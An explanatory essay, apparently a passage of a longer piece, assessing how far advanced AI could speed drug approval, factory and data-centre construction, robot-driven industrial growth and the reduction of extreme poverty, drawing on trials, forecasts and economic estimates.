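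The FDA then applied this test to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective ones for decades, which suggests that experience and reputation are poor substitutes for trials.

A good explanation of how a drug works is not enough either. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. This is a good reason to be careful with the plausible mechanism pathway, although correcting a known mutation is a more direct treatment than suppressing a symptom.

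Sharing evidence between similar treatments also has risks, because a fault in a shared component can affect every product that uses it. In June 2025 the FDA gave a virus used by the company Sarepta the status of a standard carrier for several gene therapies. BioSpace reports that the agency withdrew this status after the deaths of three patients who had received therapies with that carrier.

Early approval can also leave an ineffective drug on the market for years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, on condition that a further trial confirmed its benefit. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, against the advice of its outside experts, because it removed a protein from the brain. Its maker never established that the drug helped patients and abandoned it in 2024.

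Trials also produce knowledge that a company might not otherwise pay for. Teslo points out that many successful treatments came after earlier versions failed in informative ways. She defends testing while criticising how slowly it happens, and her proposals would make trials cheaper and more frequent. Without reliable tests, patients would also have less reason to trust an AI company's claim to have found a cure.

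### Could persuasive AI remove political obstacles?

Some expect AI to overcome political obstacles by persuading people to change the rules. Teslo describes a dinner where she gave housing as an example of a problem that depends on political will. An employee of an AI company replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their topics, did research in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

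The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information more quickly, because human experts, after coaching, could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. That information could help reveal the unseen harms of delay, since a regulator or voter might change their mind after learning how many people a rule affects.

Teslo was unconvinced, and still thinks that intelligence is often not what prevents change. Her examples, such as expensive housing and falling research productivity, are obstacles that better technology has not removed, but they do not directly test what a very persuasive AI could do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives a more specific reason for doubt: success in a conversation may not lead to influence in the real world.

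Changing a law is much harder than getting a donation. An AI can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it, and opponents of the change can use AI too. Many disputes come from conflicting interests, not ignorance. A homeowner may understand that new flats would help other people and still not want them next door. An AI might get further by designing a deal that compensates the homeowner, but someone would have to pay for it and officials would have to adopt it. If ten bodies can each block the deal, the AI would need to win over all of them.

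Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They criticise AI company leaders for ignoring these limits, and critics of AI for treating existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, they want researchers to study how to speed up drug testing, for example by finding out what prevents computer simulations from replacing some tests.

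The FDA's rules for gene editing suggest how long such reforms can take. In May 2024 Peter Marks, then head of its biologics centre, joked that companies could not visit the agency three billion times, once for each letter of the genome, according to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*. He proposed simpler approval for groups of similar treatments. The FDA issued its draft rules nearly two and a half years later, even though, as Akin notes, both parties in Congress strongly support work on rare diseases. Better arguments alone might not have shortened the wait much, because KJ's treatment, which showed that the approach could work, did not yet exist when Marks spoke.

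## How fast can laboratories, factories and power plants be built?

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Wegovy, a semaglutide injection for weight loss. Its maker, Novo Nordisk, could not produce enough, and the FDA listed semaglutide injections as in shortage from 2022 until February 2025. New factories take years to build, so in 2024 Novo Nordisk's controlling shareholder bought the manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion, and Novo Nordisk took over three of Catalent's sites.

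Most of the benefits that advocates expect from AI also require buildings and equipment. New drugs need factories, automated laboratories need robots, and AI itself needs chips and electricity. Even though a factory's design can be copied instantly, a second factory may take nearly as long to build as the first.

### Current lead times

| What the buyer needs | Typical time | What takes most of it |
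|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years, or 2–3 for a very large one | Construction, power and equipment |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years | Manufacturers' backlog |
| Large gas turbine | Up to 7 years | Manufacturers' backlog |
| Grid connection for a US power plant | About 5 years | Studies, approvals and network upgrades |
| US chip factory | About 2 years from the start of construction | Building work and installing tools |
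| Drug factory | 5–10 years | Construction, test batches and inspection |

The data-centre figures come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The International Energy Agency reported the transformer figure and S&P Global the wait for turbines, both in 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated the time for grid connections from projects completed in 2023. The chip-factory figure is an average for 1990 to 2020 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the drug-factory figure comes from PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade group.

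Most of the wait for turbines and transformers comes from manufacturing. Manufacturers have more orders than they can fill, but they expand cautiously because orders collapsed after earlier booms. Transformers also need a special steel that few mills produce, and workers wind many of the coils by hand.

Labour can be the constraint even when the equipment is available. In 2023 the chip maker TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by a year because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the tools.

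Permission matters most for grid connections. The grid operator has to study how each new power plant would affect the network, and often has to repeat the study when another developer drops out. American projects completed in 2008 took less than two years from request to operation, compared with nearly five years for those completed in 2023. AI could do the studies faster, but someone would still have to approve and build any new lines.

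These waits overlap, so the longest one determines when a project finishes. Suppose a data centre needs 18 months of building work, a transformer that takes four years to arrive, and a grid connection that takes five. If all three start on the same day, the site opens after five years. Robots that put up the building overnight would not bring the opening forward. A faster grid connection would save at most one year, because the transformer would still take four years to arrive.

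Builders can sometimes avoid a wait altogether by using existing buildings and portable equipment. Elon Musk's company xAI got its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis running in 2024, about four months after work began, by using an old appliance factory and portable gas turbines. Environmental groups objected that the turbines lacked air-pollution permits. BioNTech bought an existing drug factory in Marburg, Germany, in autumn 2020 and was making its COVID-19 vaccine there by February 2021. But companies can only convert buildings while suitable ones are available.

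### Why construction has not become faster

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that value added per American construction worker, the usual measure of productivity, fell by about 40% between 1970 and 2020, while productivity in the whole economy roughly doubled. Bad price data could have created a false decline, so they also counted houses built per worker, which had stagnated or fallen.

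Economists disagree about why construction productivity has stagnated. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and their co-authors blame local land-use rules for keeping projects, and therefore building firms, small. Small firms have little reason to invest in better methods. Goolsbee and Syverson found that work does not shift towards the states where builders are most productive, as it would in a healthy market. Buildings also differ from one another and involve many subcontractors, which makes factory methods hard to use.

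Computer-aided design, mobile phones and better power tools all spread during those fifty years, so better tools alone have not been enough. AI could coordinate subcontractors and catch design mistakes, but the rules that keep projects small would remain.

Some places already build much faster than others with existing methods. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) gives Tesla's Shanghai plant as the best comparison. It went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, while similar projects outside China typically take two years or more. Much of the delay is therefore not physically necessary.

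### AI's own building boom

AI data centres are a good test of how far money can speed up construction. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that one site, Colossus 2, will cost $58 billion at its planned full size.

The largest AI data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with 1,037 megawatts for computing. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates, and about one in five is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so New Carlisle may not be the largest.

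Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computing with the same power, Epoch AI reports. Better chips and software also let each data centre do more work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

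The computing capacity that companies add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, a surge that Epoch AI links to the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record capacity of a single site may also grow more slowly. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. A bigger site could still overtake Fairwater, but its builders would have to start soon.

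So far, limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition seem to delay data centres more than a lack of money does. The data company Sightline Climate cites these three causes in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and estimates that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be late. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, although data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that satellite images suggested 40% of American sites were at risk of delay, though the companies denied it.

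The research firm SemiAnalysis calls such claims uninformed because they take companies' announcements at face value. Over six months, it changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them. But both sides could be right, because Sightline counts a site that a company announces and never starts as late, while a careful forecaster would have left it out from the beginning.

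The AI boom shows that human builders with plenty of money can double an industry's capacity in less than a year. However, AI companies were able to outbid other industries for electricians, turbines and transformers while they were a small share of the economy, and industries could not all do this at once.

### Robots that build robots

Growth could be much faster if robots built more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or about seven months at one every three weeks.

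The idea of machines that build copies of themselves is older than modern AI. Discover's *Robot build thyself* describes a proposal for solar-powered machines that would dig up desert soil, extract metals and silicon from it, and use them to make more machines. In the article, the machines double every six months and grow from the size of a football field to cover the continent in ten years. But twenty doublings in ten years would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Delaware. Covering North America in that time would require a doubling about every four months, so small differences in the doubling time greatly change how much can be built in a decade.

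Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving office workers into manual jobs. The first two gains probably overlap, because the best firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers. The construction industry's record is another reason to doubt a gain this large.

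In the second stage, robots replace human manual workers. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and reaches this figure in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so it could copy itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
- A $100,000 robot that works day and night could do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back down to about one.

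Doublings would then get faster as engineers learned to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects between one and five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would take about two years at the fast end and seven and a half at the slow end. In the last stage, very small machines would do the building. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But animals do not have to make chips or steel, so their growth rates are weak evidence about factories.

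### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant maker Coefficient Giving, uses government data on what industries buy from each other to estimate how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that they use the production methods of 2017 and that the economy reinvests everything it produces. In *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, he finds that with factories running almost constantly, output would grow at a continuous rate of about 0.79 a year, doubling in about ten and a half months. Reinvesting only half of the output would raise the doubling time to 20 months.

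This is far faster than today's growth because companies now have little reason to build factories they cannot staff. Robots would remove the shortage of workers. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

But today's economy makes too many consumer goods, and too few machines and metals, to grow this fast immediately. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that energy production could not double within two years of full automation, and would probably take about four. The next doubling would take about two more. A thousandfold increase requires about ten doublings, so if the other eight took a year each, it would take 14 years in total. These estimates leave out any new technology, which Binder thinks makes them conservative, but they also assume that robots can already do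 every job.

### A solar system that pays for itself in days

A reader of the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* objected that solar power would limit how fast robot factories could double, because making panels takes energy. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates that limit. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels needs at least 0.69 times the payback time to double, or about seven days in this example, even if nothing else requires energy.

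Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they contain enough material to last for decades. Binder designs a panel that lasts one year, made of thin plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would roll it out on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Its light-capturing layers are made of perovskite, a type of crystal, and are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made from iron ore would store energy for the night, and aluminium cables would carry the power up to 1,000 kilometres.

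With storage and long cables, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the minimum doubling time from 7 days to 13, and including the time needed to build them raises it to 16. Across four versions of the design, Binder finds a minimum doubling time between ten days and a month, even if every step in the supply chain adds 12 days of delay. With factories as heavy and expensive as today's, the minimum is 32 days before counting construction delays.

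The design depends on plentiful robots and decades' worth of engineering progress. No company makes this kind of solar cell on a large scale. Researchers have shown that one of the battery's catalysts works for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder also used an AI model to estimate how long each factory would take to build, and most of the estimates were two to three weeks. These are the most doubtful figures in the calculation, since even the Shanghai car plant took eight months.

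### Materials, land, robots and chips

Shortages of raw materials would not stop the economy's first few doublings. Supplying 18 terawatts of solar power, close to the world's present energy use, would take about 16 million tonnes of copper, and known reserves are 980 million tonnes. Iodine and caesium reserves would run out at around 100 terawatts, but seawater contains far more iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design solar cells without caesium. If the economy used fossil fuels instead, cheap oil would run out after it had grown severalfold.

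Land sets a firmer limit. At a sunny site the film would produce about 40 watts per square metre, so 100 terawatts would need 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Algeria. Covering all the land on Earth would yield about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's energy use. This design therefore could not increase the world's energy supply a thousandfold on land, although a small robot industry could grow a thousandfold before it ran out of room.

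Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest limit on making more is the supply of reducers, precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If all the reducers made worldwide went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use by its fourth year. To reach that number, output would have to be roughly at the top of Denain and Rivière's range and then double in the following year. Their estimates assume that humans manage the expansion and that robots don't help, so AI might do better. Even in the Second World War, though, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry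 from almost nothing.

Chip production may be harder to scale up quickly than robot production. Commenters on Binder's first article suggested that advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the economy's capital, and that the economy could make up for long construction times by starting more factories. This works if the economy doubles once a year, since a factory that takes two years to build has to serve an economy only four times as large. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would double about 35 times in those two years, and builders would have to start enough factories for an economy 34 billion times larger, which is impossible. Doubling in weeks therefore requires chip factories that can be built in weeks, or an economy that needs far fewer new chips as it grows. Binder accepts that chips and robots could limit growth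 more than energy does, and that their effect is harder to calculate.

### The first working factory

Before factories can start doubling in number, someone has to build a first set that can make all of its own parts. If this took three years, ten doublings at three weeks each would add only about seven months. Most of the time would go into building the first set, while AI still depended on human builders, existing suppliers and today's rules.

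Testing could also take a long time. Engineers who want to know whether a solar film lasts a year outdoors have to wait a year or rely on a faster test that imitates the weather. If the film failed after eight months, they would have to start again.

Binder expects regulation to delay this growth but not prevent it, because factories would move to whichever country allowed them and other countries would not want to fall behind. That is plausible for robots and solar panels, which can work almost anywhere. Moving would help a drug factory less, because regulators in the countries where patients live would still have to approve its drugs.

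Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum and commented that Binder's analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because Binder calculates what physics and industrial data allow if people build as fast as they can. The same calculation lets him rule out some faster scenarios.

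### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI recommends that forecasters estimate how long a specific technology would take, given explicit assumptions about AI. It knows of only one public example, Binder's solar design. The closest earlier work left out AI. For instance, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a published design for self-copying space probes to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the reachable universe.

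Suppose a drug factory takes five years to build: one for design, one for permits, two for equipment and construction, and one for test batches and inspection. AI without robots might remove the year of design, leaving four. Robots that did the building in six months would cut the total to two and a half years. Only new rules or better tests could much shorten the two years of permits, test batches and inspection. A forecaster could vary each assumption to see which affects the total most.

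Epoch AI argues that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would invent, forecasters can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build a technology within a few years, much smarter ones could too. If they could not, forecasters could at least identify the step that delayed them and debate whether greater intelligence would overcome it.

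## Could superintelligent AI end extreme poverty?

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. In June 2025 it raised the line from $2.15, which added 125 million people to the count even though nobody had become poorer (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025).

In 2026, about 811 million people, or one in ten, live in extreme poverty, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). In 1990 the number was around 2.3 billion, and the World Bank's *Poverty* attributes most of the fall to economic growth in East and South Asia. But the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019, and the Bank expects the number to be higher in 2030 than today unless incomes grow faster.

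The countries that made the most progress have few extremely poor people left. About half of the world's poor now live in eight countries, and poverty has increased over the past decade in five of them: Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) projects that if every country stays on its present path, the global extreme poverty rate will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, adding more than 600 million people to the extremely poor. This is partly because the population of poor countries is growing by nearly 2.5% a year, five times as fast as elsewhere.

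AI would deserve more of the credit for a fall in poverty than for a fall in cancer deaths, because cancer deaths were already declining. The main complication is that rich countries could pay to end most extreme poverty without AI.

### What it would cost to give people the money

People can rise above the extreme poverty line by earning more or by being given money, and giving them money requires no new technology. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of this from household surveys in 23 countries that together have half of the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. Doing the same worldwide would cost roughly $318 billion a year, or about 0.3% of global GDP, according to Stanford's business school.

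A government that knew every household's income could top each one up to exactly the poverty line. In the 23 countries this would cost only about $30 billion a year, but nobody has such data, as *The low, low cost of ending extreme poverty* points out. Governments have to guess who is poor from what they can observe, so they give some people more than they need and miss others. AI could improve these guesses. In 2020, for example, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose who received emergency cash. If better guesses halved the extra cost of imperfect data, the total for the 23 countries would fall from $170 billion to about $100 billion.

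The estimate appears to use the old $2.15-a-day poverty line, so the cost today would be higher, but still small compared with the world economy. Giving all 811 million people the full $3 a day, whatever they already earn, would cost about $890 billion a year at American prices, or roughly 1% of world output. The actual cost would be lower because a dollar buys more in poor countries.

The poorest countries cannot pay to end extreme poverty themselves. Research cited in *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) found that countries with output below about $2,000 per person would need an anti-poverty tax of more than 50%. Rich countries could pay, but their aid grants for poverty reduction fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*.

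The best evidence suggests that large payments push up prices only slightly. The economist Dennis Egger and his colleagues found that prices rose by only about 0.1% when a charity gave Kenyan villages cash worth about 15% of the local economy. A nationwide programme could raise prices more, especially where bad roads keep extra food from reaching the market. Still, the main obstacle to ending extreme poverty this way is that the people who could fund the payments have chosen not to.

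### Growth of 20% a year

Cash payments keep people above the poverty line only while they continue, so growth would be a more lasting solution. In Amodei's dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technologies. At that rate, output per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten if the population stayed the same.

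But the population is growing. If total output grows at a rate g and the population at a rate n, output per person after t years is

$2,000 × ((1 + g)/(1 + n))^t

The table assumes that the population grows by 2.5% a year. The last column also shows how long someone on $1.50 a day would take to reach the $3 line if their income rose at the same rate as the average.

| Growth in total output | Output per person after 5 years | After 10 years | Time for income to double |
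|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4,400 | $9,700 | 4.4 years |
| 10% | $2,800 | $4,100 | 10 years |
| 5% | $2,300 | $2,500 | 29 years |

Amodei expects 20% annual growth to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. With the region's population growth, reaching China's level of around $13,000 would take about twelve years, which would still be the fastest escape from poverty in history.

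The closest precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year for decades. Amodei credits planners who adopted a few important policies, such as promoting exports, and thinks that AI advisers to finance ministries might do as well or better. But the starting point is much worse today. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) reports that output per person fell by 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa between 2016 and 2024, and by 1.2% a year in Nigeria.

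A few countries' economies have grown by 20% a year or more, mostly after finding oil, as Guyana's did from 2020 to 2024. But oil money can go to a few people, as it did in Equatorial Guinea, where average income rose sharply while most people stayed poor. The same could happen if AI raised output mainly in mines and automated factories.

Some economists expect far less growth from AI. The International Monetary Fund estimates that wide adoption of AI would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% after ten years, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). In Amodei's scenario, output would be six times as large. The IMF does not assume that AI can do nearly all work, so the two figures differ mostly because of different views on how capable AI will become.

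Amodei is less confident about growth than about medicine, partly because economies are so complex. He doubts that even a powerful AI could plan a whole economy, and he thinks governments would not and should not hand over economic policy to an AI. Corruption is another obstacle, because it makes countries poorer and poverty encourages more corruption.

Mahler's figures support this caution. In 43 countries, extreme poverty is not on course to fall to 10% by 2050, and all but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. To end extreme poverty, AI would therefore have to work in the places where plans most often fail. The figures don't prove that these problems cause the poverty, since poverty can also lead to conflict and weak government.

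### Why poor countries may gain later

Cheap labour makes automation less profitable. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker earns $2,000, so the same robot would cost $48,000 a year more than the worker it replaced. Poor countries also have higher interest rates, less reliable electricity and fewer engineers.

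Latham-Proença uses these differences to estimate how far poor countries would lag behind. If the cost of machines halves every h years, and machines are R times more expensive relative to labour in the poor country, the lag is

h × log₂(R)

If costs halve every three years and R is 10, poor countries automate about ten years after rich ones. Suppose AI eventually adds 16 percentage points to annual growth. A country that gets this boost ten years late ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the delay. If AI takes over only half of the work that people now do, the same delay leaves the country with a little over half of that income.

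The country still becomes much richer in this model, but later than it could have. The size of the loss depends on the growth boost and the ten-year lag, which are both uncertain assumptions. The largest boost comes from another theoretical model, and the lag is a judgement based on older technologies. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

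AI could also remove the jobs that helped earlier countries grow. Much of East Asia became richer by selling goods made by low-paid workers, and India and the Philippines have sold services such as programming and call centres. If machines do this work more cheaply in rich countries, countries that are still poor may have less to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that AI could reverse half a century of gains from trade. AI tends to reduce the need for labour and raw materials, which many poor countries export, and the profits may go to a few firms in rich countries.

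These losses would fall mainly on countries that already have export industries. A farmer who grows most of her own food doesn't depend on call-centre work, and could benefit from cheaper medicine, tools and solar panels. Coefficient Giving also accepts that if AI can do office work long before robots can do physical work, countries with many young workers could specialise in physical goods.

The World Bank expects the first gains in the poorest countries to come from more productive farms and household businesses. Poor adults are only slightly less likely to work than others, but they earn far less. Raising their pay towards that of similar workers who are not poor could cut poverty by nearly half. AI might help through better advice, schooling and health care, all of which researchers have begun to test.

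### Trials in clinics, businesses and schools

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Kenya, added an AI assistant to its medical records software to warn staff about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested whether patients also did better.

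Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, to work with or without an AI assistant. Each group treated roughly 4,700 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But that result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

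Experts judged that the assistant improved the clinical officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but patients' results changed little. One reason may be that about 98% of patients did well anyway. Another is that staff often ignored good advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 urgent warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but staff fully followed only about a fifth of them.

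At four cents per patient, the assistant is so cheap that even a small benefit would be worth having. If the researchers' central estimate is right and it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, each one cost $8 to prevent.

The results for small businesses were more mixed. From May to November 2023, researchers gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners of already weak businesses did nearly 10% worse, while owners of strong ones may have done over 15% better.

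Both kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A much better AI might notice that an owner was about to make a bad choice and explain why it was bad. It would still need to know things about the business that the owner might not think to mention.

Gains in schools have been clearer. In Nigeria, secondary school students who used an AI tutor for six weeks scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, according to *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* equates the overall gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, which covers English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, to nearly two years of typical learning. That figure is so large partly because students in many poor countries normally learn very little in a year.

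Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a newer trial in Sierra Leone, in which researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms with 1,763 pupils to normal mathematics lessons or to lessons that used Google's Gemini about half the time. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

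Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers limited some pupils' gains. The classes also needed tablets or computers and trained teachers who planned the lessons, so the software alone did not produce the gain.

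Many farmers use AI advisers, but there is less evidence that the advice helps them. Digital Green reports in *Cultivating the Future* (2026) that its AI adviser, FarmerChat, has more than a million users. But J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that usage figures cannot show whether a tool improves people's lives. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a planned trial in 600 Kenyan villages that should provide better evidence, because it will measure harvests and household income.

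A phone service in the Indian state of Odisha sends farmers recorded messages and lets them ask human experts questions. It reaches almost seven million farmers for $0.15 each a year, according to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*. AI could answer more questions at a similar price, but a farmer who learns which fertiliser to use still has to be able to buy it.

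### The last mile

The last mile is the final stage of delivery, from a warehouse or clinic to the person who needs the product. The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, finished its main trial in 2014. The World Health Organization waited for further evidence from pilot programmes before recommending wide use in 2021, and countries began routine vaccination beyond the pilot areas in 2024.

Even then, a nurse has to keep the vaccine cold and a parent has to bring the child for four doses. If 90% of children turn up for each dose, only 66% receive all four. A single-dose vaccine, which AI might help design, would raise the share of children fully vaccinated to 90%.

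Small practical problems can matter more than the quality of the product. In 2010 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues reported a trial in rural Rajasthan, India, where childhood vaccines were already free. Only 6% of young children in ordinary villages had received the full set. Reliable monthly vaccination camps raised this to 18%, and adding a gift of lentils for each visit and metal plates for finishing the course raised it to 39%. Both gains came without a better vaccine, though most children still did not get every dose.

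Even a low price can keep people from getting bed nets, which protect them from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. When Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas offered nets to pregnant women at Kenyan clinics, raising the price from nothing to 60 cents cut the share who took one by 60 percentage points. If AI halved the cost of making a net, many families would still go without unless someone else paid.

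AI could help with parts of last-mile delivery, such as predicting which clinics will run out of vaccine or planning drone deliveries. It might help even more once patients reach a clinic. Agweyu and colleagues note that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of these patients needed better care, and an AI that worked well could provide some of it.

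### Water pipes and mobile phones

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama argues that the difficulty of carrying out plans limits growth more than a shortage of intelligence does. He describes an engineer at an AI company who expected AI to bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that people already know how to build a good water system, but residents do not want to pay higher bills, water workers fear for their jobs, shop owners do not want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs also profit from reselling water and will fight to keep doing so.

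He goes too far in concluding that a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way to overcome them. AI could help a city find leaks, expose stolen funds or work out how to compensate the workers, but the city would still have to protect the people who carried out the plan.

Mobile phones are the best counterexample, and Amodei uses them to argue that some technologies will spread through markets without help from aid agencies. In much of Africa, people once waited years for a state company to install a landline. Mobile companies could sell a phone and a few minutes of calls to anyone near a mast. Each buyer benefited at once, without needing the neighbours to agree or a cable to be laid under the street.

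Phones then made other services possible. M-Pesa, which lets Kenyans send money by text message, began in 2007. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of all Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty. That is a remarkable result for a private service, but much poverty can remain after a very successful technology has spread. By Mahler's figures, close to half of sub-Saharan Africa's population still lives in extreme poverty.

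AI could turn some public projects into products that people can buy for themselves. For example, a cheap and reliable home water filter would let people avoid many of the disputes over pipes. Medical advice on a phone could help someone who lives far from a doctor. It is much harder to imagine a product that replaces the roads, courts or peace that people need to sell their crops and keep what they earn.

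### Sharing the wealth from AI

AI could also reduce poverty by making rich countries so wealthy that ending it costs them very little. If world output doubled and the cost of the transfers stayed the same, they would take 0.15% of output instead of 0.3%. But cost alone doesn't determine how much governments give. Aid grants for poverty reduction have fallen back to their 2015 level, even though the world economy has grown a great deal since then.

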